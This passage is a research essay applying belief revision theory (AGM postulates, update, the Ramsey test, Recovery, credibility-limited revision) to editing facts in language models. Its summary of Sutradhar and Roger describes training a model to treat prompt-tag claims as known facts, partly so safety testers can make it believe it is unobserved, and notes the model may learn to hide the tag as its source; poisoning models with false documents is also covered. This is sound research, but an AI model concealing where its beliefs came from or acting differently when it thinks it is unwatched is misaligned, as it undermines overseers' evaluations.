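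Adding dates makes the choice between correction and update explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Katsuno and Mendelzon to pair each sentence with a time. In a correction, the model should accept that the Eiffel Tower has been in Rome since 1889, which contradicts "in Paris in 1889". In an update, it should accept only that the tower is in Rome now, which is consistent with the tower having been in Paris in 1889. The usual triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) has no place for a date, so the editor has to show which change is meant some other way, for example in the wording of the request.

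### Conditioning and imaging

The same choice arises for credences. Conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule, removes every world in which the new sentence is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that P(q | p) = P(q & p) / P(p). Imaging, which David Lewis introduced in 1976, instead moves each world's probability to the nearest world in which the new sentence is true. Gärdenfors notes that update is essentially imaging applied to full beliefs.

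In the book example, suppose the agent gives the book-only world a probability of 0.7 and the magazine-only world 0.3. Conditioning on the book being there lowers the probability of the magazine to 0. Imaging moves the 0.3 to the world with both, so the probability of the magazine stays at 0.3.

With some invented numbers for the tower, the gap is much larger:

| World | Before | After conditioning on "in Rome" | After imaging on "in Rome" |
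|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Paris for the fair, and still there | 0.9990 | 0 | 0 |
| Always in Rome, with no link to the fair | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Built in Paris for the fair, later moved to Rome | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9991 |

The model initially assigns a probability of 99.91% to the tower having been built for the fair. Conditioning reduces this to 10%, because it keeps only the two Rome worlds, and the model gave the one where the tower was not built for the fair nine times the probability of the other. Imaging leaves it at 99.91%, provided that the world where the tower was moved counts as the nearest one to ours.

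Bayesians can still handle events. If the new sentence is "workers moved the tower from Paris to Rome last year", conditioning leaves only the last world and makes the fair certain. Problems arise when the editor means that the tower has moved but the reasoner conditions only on "the tower is in Rome". Anyone who scores edits against a Bayesian reasoner therefore has to decide first which sentence that reasoner learns.

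### The Ramsey test

So far the agent has accepted the new sentence. Supposition seems to need only one more step, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested as a test for "if" sentences. In Gärdenfors's description, you add the "if" part hypothetically to your beliefs, make the smallest adjustments that restore consistency, and see whether you now accept the "then" part. Writing p > q for "if p, then q", the test is

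p > q ∈ K exactly when q ∈ K ∗ p

For example, the model should accept "if the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy" exactly when revising its beliefs by "the tower is in Rome" would make it believe that the tower is in Italy. It could work out the revised beliefs K ∗ p, read off the answer and go back to its original beliefs K, so it doesn't have to adopt the revised ones.

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that this conflicts with the AGM postulates if conditional sentences count as ordinary beliefs. The example of the book and the magazine shows why. Ann, Ben and Cleo start with no opinion about what is on the table. Ann learns that the magazine is there, Ben learns that exactly one of the two is there, and Cleo learns that the magazine is there and the book is not.

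If Ann were to accept that the book is on the table, Vacuity would have her keep believing that the magazine is there, so by the Ramsey test she believes "if the book is there, so is the magazine". By the same reasoning, Ben believes "if the book is there, the magazine is not". What Cleo learned implies what Ann and Ben each learned, so her belief set contains everything in theirs, including both conditionals. If Cleo then accepts that the book is on the table after all, the test commits her to believing both that the magazine is there and that it isn't, which violates Consistency.

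Intuitively, Cleo should have dropped Ben's "if" sentence when she learned that the magazine was the one on the table. But a belief set that only grows can't drop anything. Bonanno avoids the problem by keeping "if" sentences out of belief sets.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to use update in the test. If a robot put the book on the table, Ben would no longer expect the magazine to be absent, so Cleo would not inherit contradictory beliefs. Gärdenfors reports that a version of the test built on update is consistent. The world-by-world postulate, too, implies that an agent who believes more beforehand ends up believing at least as much afterwards. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* shows that this is incompatible with the AGM postulates, so we cannot simply add the world-by-world postulate to them.

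Language models answer questions such as "if the tower were in Rome, would it be in Italy?" If a tester counts these answers among an edited model's beliefs, the tester can't also require them to satisfy the Ramsey test and all the AGM postulates. The result shows that no model could meet all of these requirements except in trivial cases.

### Supposing and learning

Bonanno argues that supposing something differs from learning it, even when the sentence is the same. In his example, he believes that his colleague Louis, who never comes to parties, is afraid of company. If Bonanno supposes that Louis went to yesterday's party, he expects that Louis was anxious and left early. If he learned that Louis went, he would need an explanation, perhaps that Louis is taking medication or was never afraid of company, and he might no longer expect Louis to have left early. Bonanno also cites an experiment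 in which people changed their estimates of one event less when they supposed another event had happened than when they learned that it had.

Isaac Levi thought that the AGM model was really a theory of supposition, of reasoning "for the sake of the argument". Bonanno's formal results support the view that it can be read this way, because he shows that both revision and update can describe which "if" sentences an agent believes at a single moment, without any new information. He concludes that if Levi is right, AI needs a different theory for learning.

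That conclusion may be too strong, since a theory that fits supposition might also fit learning. But the example of Louis shows what to look for in an edited model. A model that supposes the tower is in Rome can keep the same beliefs about guidebooks, while a model that has learned it needs to explain why so many guidebooks place it in Paris. That explanation depends on whether the tower moved.

### What the common datasets ask for

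Most editing datasets don't specify whether an edit is a correction, an update or a supposition. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit is usually just a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation around it. We have to infer the kind of change from how the new answer relates to the truth.

| Kind of data | The new answer | Closest reading |
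|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Depends on what the tester supplies | Correction, if the model was wrong and the new answer is right |
| CounterFact (built to test ROME) | A false object in place of a true one | Supposition, although the tests treat it as a belief |
| Facts dated after the model's training | True and new | Usually an update |
| Known errors of a particular model | True, and true before the edit | Correction |

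Some items don't fit any reading well. Hase and colleagues found that zsRE includes the claim that Los Angeles is known for its food and labels it false. CounterFact has the prompt "Tom Hank's profession is a" with the single answer "actor", though a web search lists 13 professions for him. An edit that gives him another profession suggests that he took up a new job and kept acting if it is an update, but that he may never have been an actor if it is a correction. The dataset doesn't indicate which to expect.

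Hase and colleagues' larger complaint is that almost all evaluations test edits that turn true answers into false ones, while most people who want to edit a model want to correct false answers. Hase and his co-authors had found in earlier work that injecting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief, so a high score on CounterFact is weak evidence that a method can fix mistakes.

Testing real corrections is difficult because testers have to find errors that the particular model makes. As models improve, the remaining errors lie in harder subjects, such as graduate-level science, where even labeling the direct answer takes an expert, let alone labeling its consequences. Testers could instead plant errors and then remove them, but the results might depend on how they planted the errors.

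Hase and colleagues think it is more promising to use facts from after a model's training ended, such as facts from 2024 for a model trained on text up to 2023, but they doubt that such edits resemble correcting old misunderstandings. The distinction between revision and update explains why. If a country has elected a new president since the model was trained, the model's old answer was right at the time, and its beliefs about the past don't need to change.

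A recent date doesn't guarantee that an edit is an update. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment on implanted beliefs that used an invented claim that the physics laboratory CERN announced a new fundamental force in March 2026. The announcement would be an event, but the force would have existed all along. A model that accepts the claim should update its list of announcements and correct its beliefs about physics.

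### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tested the boundary between supposing and believing. They wanted a model that treats any claim in its prompt as something it already knows. This would help safety researchers see how a model behaves when it believes, for instance, that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document finetuning can implant such beliefs, but it needs a new training run for each set of claims.

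Their alternative is to train one model on documents about thousands of false facts. A tag before each document contains the fact that the document assumes. After training, they put a tag with a new false fact at the start of an ordinary conversation and ask questions that depend on that fact. They count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

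On simple questions about unseen facts, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. These two figures may include some answers that cite the prompt, because an appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000. For claims from two public datasets, the rate without citations rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range.

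The original model sometimes answered as if a claim in the tag were true, but it almost always attributed the claim to its source. We would expect a model to treat a supposition this way. Training made these attributions much less common, even for facts that were not in the training data.

To check whether the change was only in what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into the words they point towards. Words like "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model processed a false claim. In the trained model, they came up no more often for a false claim than for a true one. This is some evidence against the idea that the model privately rejects the claim while writing as if it were true, but it isn't decisive, because a model absorbed in a supposition might not represent its premise as false either.

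Other results look more like supposition. Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings so that the model goes back to its old answer when the tag is gone, which is how a supposition should behave under the Ramsey test. The model also gave up its claims under challenge more readily than models finetuned on a single fact. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger attribute most of its apparent belief to following the tag.

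They define "believes" as behaving as if the fact were true, so the belief rate can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that supposes it without saying so. A further stage of training makes this problem worse because it rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. They accept that this could teach the model to keep quiet about the tag rather than to believe the fact. They don't claim to have produced belief in statements about the model's own situation, which matter most for safety tests.

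The experiment also left the model to determine whether each edit was a correction or an update, because the tag contains only a bare sentence. In one example, the trained Qwen model called the true account outdated, as if the world had changed. In another, a Llama model received the claim that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978, along with a question that mentioned an office in Albuquerque in 1975. The model treated the claim as a correction and described Albuquerque as an early location, not the founding site. That answer implies that Microsoft had an office three years before it was founded.

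## Choosing a model of the stored beliefs: closed belief sets or belief bases

What an edit should remove depends on what the model believed beforehand. We can describe those beliefs as a closed belief set, which includes all their consequences, or as a belief base, a finite list from which the model derives other beliefs when needed.

Closed belief sets contain many sentences that nobody would normally call beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if you believe that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, your belief set also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". It also contains every theorem of logic, so logicians call such an agent logically omniscient. With a belief base, the sentence about Dickens is merely derived from the one about Shakespeare, so you lose it if you stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.

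### The tower edit, worked both ways

Suppose the five beliefs about the tower form a belief base. "The tower is in France" isn't on the list, but it follows from beliefs 1, 2 and 4. Before adding "the tower is in Rome", we find the smallest groups of listed sentences that rule it out and remove at least one sentence from each group, a method called kernel contraction. Here the only such group contains just belief 1, "the tower is in Paris".

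Once we remove belief 1, nothing on the list supports "the tower is in France", so we lose that belief too. After we add that the tower is in Rome, the list implies that it is in Italy. The belief about the Paris fair stays, because it isn't needed to rule out Rome. This leaves only the first of the four outcomes in the earlier table, and we didn't have to rank any beliefs.

In a closed set, by contrast, "the tower is in France" can remain after "in Paris" is removed, but only if the revised set says that Rome is in France or drops the rule about cities and countries. Only an ordering of the beliefs can exclude those outcomes.

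However, the base gives the intuitive answer only because of what we put on the list. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, in which case it arguably belongs on the list too. That sentence, "Rome is in Italy" and the rule about cities then form a second group that rules out Rome. We must remove one of the three, and the base doesn't determine which.

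A base can also lose too much. Gärdenfors describes a database that contains the rule that all European swans are white and must be revised to accommodate a black swan from Sweden. If revision removes the rule, a closed set can keep "all European swans except this one are white", which it already contained. A base loses this weaker rule along with the original unless someone adds it.

### The recovery postulate

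The two pictures also disagree about what happens when an agent gives up a belief and later accepts it again. AGM contraction satisfies a postulate called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

In words, if the agent gives up p and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return. This requirement is meant to stop contraction from removing more beliefs than necessary. It seems right when someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again.

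To see why closed sets satisfy Recovery, suppose the agent believes both p and q. Its belief set K then also contains "if p, then q", because q implies it. In this logic, the conditional is true whenever p is false, so adding it to beliefs that don't imply p can't make them imply p. Every largest subset of K that doesn't imply p therefore contains the conditional, and so does their intersection. If the agent later adds p back, p and the conditional together imply q.

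A standard counterexample to Recovery uses Cleopatra. You read in a book that she had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you give up the belief that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery then requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel. This happens because "If she had a child, she had a son and a daughter" stayed in your belief set.

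A base avoids this. It lists the beliefs about the son and the daughter but not the conditional, so nothing brings those beliefs back. Bases satisfy a different postulate, Relevance, which allows the agent to drop a sentence only if it would help to imply p.

Recovery still has defenders. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that recovery expresses an important intuition about minimal change, and that anyone who takes minimal change seriously needs some postulate like it. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) finds recovery natural when contraction is interpreted in terms of "if" sentences, but more doubtful for actual changes of belief.

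Recovery is also hard to do without in closed sets. One known alternative, severe withdrawal, doesn't let a person give up unrelated beliefs independently. If a scholar can stop believing that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she can't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction for closed sets without Recovery as an open problem.

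For an ordinary fact edit, Recovery makes no difference. Revising by "the tower is in Rome" means first giving up "the tower is not in Rome", so the conditionals that Recovery preserves all begin "if the tower is not in Rome" and are trivially true once the tower is in Rome.

Whether a model satisfies Recovery matters when an editor deletes a fact without replacing it, for example to protect someone's privacy. Suppose a model believes that a woman lives at a certain address in Lyon, and the editor removes the belief that she lives in Lyon. If the model satisfied Recovery, anyone could then get her address back by telling the model that she lives in Lyon. The editor should therefore want Recovery to fail for deletions like this.

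### Same beliefs, different bases

Two bases can have the same consequences and still respond differently to new information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it.

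They then learn that the party won't support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she won't. Their belief sets were the same, so the sets alone can't explain the difference. AGM theorists have to say that Abe and Bob have different selection functions.

The main advantage of a base is that it records some of the structure behind the beliefs. A base can also represent different contradictory states, whereas only one closed belief set is inconsistent, because a contradiction implies every sentence. An agent with a base can therefore add the new sentence first and remove any conflict afterwards.

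The disadvantage of a base is that the result of a change depends on how the beliefs are worded. If a base stores "the tower is in Paris and was built for the 1889 fair" as a single sentence, removing the claim about Paris also removes the claim about the fair, which would remain if the two were stored separately. Gärdenfors has argued that a closed set with an entrenchment ordering can provide much of the computational advantage of a base, but someone then has to put the structure that the closed set lacks into the ordering.

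### What a language model derives

Nobody can read a list of explicit beliefs off a language model's weights, so we can't look up its belief base. A closed belief set is a poor description too, because models often fail to combine two stored facts.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. The models answered about 97% of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday or closest friend. When a question combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, they scored about 1%. Adding combined facts to the pretraining text raised the score to as much as 76% in a GPT-2 model, but only for people who had appeared in such combinations. For everyone else the score stayed at 1% to 2%, so the models hadn't learned a general way to combine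 facts.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on which of them it has only seen alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on invented facts and some two-step combinations of them. The model learned to handle new combinations if their second fact had already been the second step of a combination in training, even when the first fact had never been in one. It failed when the second fact had only appeared alone.

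Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the layers divide the work. The lower layers find the intermediate answer, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact about it. When the model has seen a fact only on its own, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on. Running the text through the same layers twice greatly reduced the problem.

If edited models work in the same way, the tower edit should have uneven effects. To answer "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", the model uses the edited fact first and then "Rome is in Italy", which it has probably combined with many other facts. To answer "Which river runs through the city with the best-known tower by Eiffel's company?", it needs the edited fact at a later step, so it should fail more often. This is only a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch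 and didn't edit them. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related pattern in finetuned models, including GPT-4o. These models couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

More capable models derive more from the facts they store. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them and 34% of three-step questions. No model he tested did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's two-step score was 60% with meaningless filler in the prompt, a count from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. So a model's derived beliefs depend partly on how much computation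 it can do before answering.

A language model is probably best described as a belief base with a limited ability to derive consequences, many of which are also stored separately. A closed set can still serve as the standard if we follow Levi and treat it as what the model is committed to. But to decide whether "the tower is in France" should be removed, an evaluator has to specify which beliefs count as basic, which is part of choosing a deduction anchor.

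### Keeping the list outside the model

Another option is to write the list down. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFLEX, a system that builds a graph of beliefs for each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. REFLEX counts the model as believing a statement if the model answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would together imply each possible answer, then for statements that would imply those, and so on. It checks whether the model believes each statement and each inference, and adds the negation of every statement. This produces an average of more than 350 statements per question. A solver then changes the true and false labels to minimise a total penalty. The penalty for changing a label or breaking an inference is larger when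 the model is more confident in it.

For example, the model believed that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and was more confident about spiders. The claim about spiders conflicted with the model's other beliefs, so the solver changed that claim's label to false.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of inferences whose conclusion the system believes, counting only inferences whose premises it also believes. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set and from 80.2% to 80.0% on another. Making beliefs consistent can spread mistakes as well as correct them. In one case, the model strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

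REFLEX repairs existing contradictions and doesn't take in new facts. ERASE, described in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is closer to editing. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system stores text outside the model and puts the relevant parts in the prompt. ERASE stores short facts, each with a history of when it was true or false.

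When a new document arrives, ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to it. A language model then classifies each fact as supported, unaffected or made false by the document. The model may rewrite a false fact into a true one. For example, given an article about the death of Elizabeth II, it can change the stored name of Scotland's head of state to Charles III. Finally, ERASE adds the new facts from the document.

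Li and colleagues tested this on news articles and on simulated conversations between people whose lives change. On the news questions and on changes that the conversations stated outright, ERASE beat standard retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with one model and 6 to 10 with another. Accuracy was much lower when the system had to infer the changes. If Bob mentions that he has left Microsoft for Google, for instance, the system should infer that Jane at Microsoft is no longer his coworker. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B on facts that had changed once:

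| Method | Changes stated outright | Changes that must be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 57.8% | 22.2% |
| Short facts, never edited | 62.6% | 26.4% |
| ERASE | 65.3% | 26.5% |

More than half of the gain in the first column comes from splitting the text into short facts. Editing those facts adds almost nothing in the second column. Li and colleagues found that the system often failed to retrieve the facts that needed changing. Given an article saying that the tower has moved to Rome, the system would probably retrieve "the tower is in Paris", but might not retrieve "you can walk from the Louvre to the tower". ERASE can store such consequences as separate facts, so they aren't automatically removed when the facts that support them are.

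### When to stop working out consequences

Full coherence takes a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. No real agent can store a closed belief set either, because it is infinite.

ERASE does much of this work when a document arrives. With the Mixtral model, it used about 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to add one piece of a conversation and about 1,700 to answer a question. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt used 7,300 tokens per question but gave more accurate answers. At those rates, ERASE uses fewer tokens in total once there are about eight questions per addition.

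Hase and colleagues complain that comparisons of editing methods don't control for how much computation each method uses. They also argue that an agent with other goals shouldn't spend all its time making its beliefs coherent. People usually think about a surprising fact for a while and then return to other things, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

A sensible rule is to work out a consequence if the expected harm from getting it wrong is greater than the effort of working it out. A travel assistant should work out which country the tower is now in and which airport is nearest, but it can ignore what the move would mean for the history of Italian ironwork until someone asks.

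This only excuses a model for missing consequences it hasn't worked out yet, not for keeping old answers it has stored separately, such as "the tower is in France". So even an editor with limited resources should look for old answers that conflict with the new fact before working out new ones.

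## Deciding whether the new fact should be accepted at all

Under both the Success postulate and the efficacy score, a new sentence should always be accepted. People don't always accept new information. In *Revising the AGM Postulates*, Fermé (1999) gives the example of two friends. We believe Marco when he says he had lunch with his father today, but we don't believe Elías when he says he had lunch with King Gustav.

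### Revision without Success

The simplest way to allow for rejection is credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) set out in *Credibility Limited Revision*. Take an ordinary AGM revision ∗ and a set C of credible sentences. Then

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise

David Makinson's screened revision makes a set A of core beliefs immune to revision. If p is consistent with the core beliefs the agent actually holds, K ∩ A, the agent accepts p and keeps all of those beliefs. Otherwise it changes nothing.

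Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a claim. In Fermé's example, a child reports that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase. The parent believes that the vase is broken but not that a dinosaur did it. A function f picks out the part to accept, usually something that p implies:

K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

Semi-revision, which Sven Ove Hansson designed for belief bases, adds the new sentence to the base B and then removes enough sentences to restore consistency. With ⊥ for a contradiction,

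B ? p = (B ∪ {p}) ÷ ⊥

The new sentence p has no priority here, so the agent may remove it after adding it. The agent may end up believing neither p nor its negation.

We can apply all four to "the tower is in Rome" and "2 + 2 = 5". If arithmetic is part of the logic, "2 + 2 = 5" is a contradiction. An AGM agent must still accept it, and therefore comes to believe every sentence.

| Method | "The tower is in Rome" | "2 + 2 = 5" |
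|---|---|---|
| Credibility-limited | The agent revises fully if the sentence is in C, and otherwise keeps the tower in Paris | The agent rejects it, as long as C contains no contradictions |
| Screened | The agent accepts it unless its core beliefs rule it out | The agent rejects it, because a contradiction is not consistent with any core |
| Selective | The agent might accept only that Rome has a tower, perhaps a copy | The agent might accept only that 2 + 2 is more than 3, which it already believed |
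| Semi-revision | The agent drops "in Paris", "in Rome" or both | The agent adds it and has to remove it again |

Screened revision can also determine part of what follows from an edit. If "Rome is in Italy" and the rule about cities and countries are core beliefs, the agent must keep both, which excludes the two outcomes that leave the tower in France. The core then serves as a deduction anchor. Hansson and colleagues define a version that uses the core only to decide whether to accept p, so that version needs a separate condition to protect the core beliefs.

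### Postulates in place of Success

Credibility-limited and screened revision satisfy Relative Success: either p ∈ K ∘ p or K ∘ p = K. Selective revision satisfies Proxy Success if p implies f(p) and applying f twice gives the same result as applying it once. Proxy Success means that the agent accepts some sentence q that p implies, and that hearing q alone would have had the same effect. In semi-revision, the agent either accepts p or gains no new beliefs.

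For credibility-limited revision, Hansson and colleagues proved that particular conditions on C correspond to particular postulates. They assume throughout that logically equivalent sentences are equally credible.

| Condition on the credible set | Postulate that the revision then satisfies |
|---|---|
| Single sentence closure: if p is credible, so is anything p implies | Strict Improvement: if the agent would accept p, it would accept anything p implies |
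| Disjunctive completeness: "p or q" is credible only if p or q is | Disjunctive Distribution: the agent would accept "p or q" only if it would accept p or would accept q |
| Negation completeness: p or its negation is credible | Disjunctive Success: the agent would accept p or would accept its negation |
| Element consistency: no contradiction is credible | Strong Consistency: the result is always consistent |
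| Expansive credibility: anything compatible with K is credible | Vacuity |

C should not have to contain everything its members jointly imply. Someone with no view on the tower's hours can find both "the tower is open on Mondays" and "the tower is closed on Mondays" credible without finding their conjunction credible.

Expansive credibility is also doubtful, because it makes the agent believe any claim on which it has no opinion. Hansson and colleagues use a related case to show that Subexpansion causes trouble once an agent can reject claims. Suppose an agent has no view on whether Australia has a living tree from the time of the dinosaurs. It rejects the claim that Australia has a living dinosaur, and also the claim that Australia has both the dinosaur and the tree. Subexpansion would require it to believe in the tree after hearing the combined claim, even though it rejected that claim.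 Hansson and colleagues therefore apply Subexpansion only when the agent has accepted the first claim.

### Claims that need an explanation

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) rejects single sentence closure, the rule that anything implied by a credible sentence is also credible. If you hear that a five-year-old had lunch with King Charles today, you may not believe it, but you may believe a fuller report that King Charles visited a local school and the child had lunch with him there. The fuller report implies the shorter claim, so single sentence closure would make the shorter claim credible on its own.

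Grove places each world at a single distance from the agent's beliefs. Booth and Varzinczak's alternative gives each world a lower and an upper rank. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest upper rank among the worlds where p is true, and keeps every one of those worlds whose lower rank is no higher than that. In an interval order, no world's lower rank exceeds its upper rank, so at least one world always qualifies. A biorder also allows worlds whose upper rank is below their lower rank. If one of these has the smallest upper rank, there may be no world that qualifies, and the agent then rejects p and keeps its old beliefs.

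Suppose the world where workers moved the tower to Rome has a lower rank of 2 and an upper rank of 3, and the world where the tower is in Rome but nobody moved it has a lower rank of 3 and an upper rank of 1. The limit for "the tower is in Rome" is 1. Both worlds have lower ranks above 1, so the agent rejects the claim. The claim "workers moved the tower to Rome" is true only in the first world, and its limit is 3. That world's lower rank is 2, which is below the limit, so the agent accepts the claim.

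Booth and Varzinczak prove that if the biorder satisfies a weak form of transitivity, this procedure is a credibility-limited revision built on an interval order. If the biorder is fully transitive, the underlying revision is ordinary AGM revision. In place of single sentence closure, they require only that if p and q are each credible, so is "p or q". An agent that rejects "it is in Rome" but accepts "it is in Rome and somebody moved it" must therefore find "it is in Rome and nobody moved it" incredible.

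### Who decides

A normal edit request states a claim without a source. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context, and it makes it harder to solve another problem they raise, which is how readily a model should accept edits. Someone testing an editing tool wants a completely corrigible model, one that accepts any edit, because a good tool should work even on the model's most basic beliefs. But we understand the consequences of those edits least. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues allow that a revision process may not need to handle 2 + 2 = 5. A public chatbot, by contrast, will receive false claims from its users and should doubt some of them. Developers may also want it to resist finetuning that removes its safety training. Without a source, a tester can't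 know whether to reward the model for accepting the new fact or for doubting it.

I think much of this conflict disappears once we specify who decides whether to accept the new fact. With ROME, the person making the edit decides. The formula returns a new weight matrix for any fact, and the method has no step where the model could reject it. A developer can also add a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model. In a conversation, the model itself has to accept or reject the user's claim.

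The credible set can therefore belong to the editor, filter and model together. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, use "scope" for the set of inputs that an agent would accept. An efficacy score estimates how much of a test set lies within that scope, but it does not measure whether the scope is right.

Sutradhar and Roger trained their model to accept corrections only through the tag in its prompt. In principle this suits both the tool tester and the public, since the model could believe whatever is in the tag and doubt everything else. But the training seems to have made the model less doubtful of text outside the tag too. When they put false statements there, words like "false" came up less in the trained models' internal states than in the original model's. The trained model also didn't fully accept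 what was in the tag, since it still tended to attribute facts dated after its original training to the prompt.

### Whether models weigh the source

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources during finetuning, a finding that Hase and colleagues cite in favour of editing. But a one-sentence edit gives the model no record of reliability to learn from.

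Models plainly trained on false documents generally accept the false claims, at least when questioned directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on such documents and found that they chose the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after truthful training. Models trained on false posts about Australian bushfires also kept asserting that people had been arrested for arson, even when they did not retain the inflated number of arrests. This resembles selective revision, although nobody chose which part the models would keep.

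A filter needs a good signal of reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that weighs each claim by its reliability. When every claim had the same reliability, the system scored 67.1, worse than the 73.5 from keeping the latest claim. The developers then had it estimate reliability from the speaker's wording, so that "maybe" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. With this change, it scored 100 on a test of conflicting claims, compared with 25 for keeping the latest claim and 83 for a language model that read all the statements. It failed when the confident speakers were wrong, which makes it seriously vulnerable to confident liars.

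In conversation, models have mostly been poor at weighing sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (*Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. When two sites differed in reliability, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at keeping correct answers, but no better at weighing sources.

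The models had some information about which sites were reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them to rate the site first, the models' ratings correlated with published ones at 0.41. The size of the models' changes then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So part of the problem is that models don't use the information they have about a source unless prompted to.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models share a consistent ranking of sources, which seems to contradict this. But the models were choosing between two sources that disagreed about invented facts, so their own knowledge played no part. Repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could also reverse their preference. Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't reliably work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), four models summarized a reliable source alongside a Reddit post they had been told to disregard, and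 the post still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries.

### Failure or correct refusal

A model that rejects many claims isn't necessarily good at judging them. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two by challenging a model both when it is right and when it is wrong. Let H be the share of cases in which it gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

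d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the model distinguishes correction from manipulation, and c measures how reluctant it is to give in at all. Suppose one model gives in to 90% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, while a second gives in to 40% and 10%, respectively. Both have a d′ of about 1.03, but c is −0.77 for the first and 0.77 for the second. The second model resists far more manipulation only because it is more reluctant to give in to any user.

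Of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested, only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to give in and four worse at discriminating. Telling the models to change an answer only when given verifiable evidence mostly changed how readily they gave in, and improved discrimination in only one. Some models that readily gave up correct answers still never broke a rule against changing the accounts of unverified customers. So a model's resistance to a false claim doesn't predict whether it will refuse to act improperly.

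An evaluator should therefore decide which edits the model ought to accept before calculating efficacy. If an authorized person changes the weights, low efficacy is a failure of the tool, even when the new fact is false, because that person has already decided that the model should accept it. If a stranger in a conversation insists that the tower is in Rome, the model should reject the claim, and the test should not penalize it for doing so. The test also needs to include true corrections, because otherwise a model that rejects every correction would get a perfect score.

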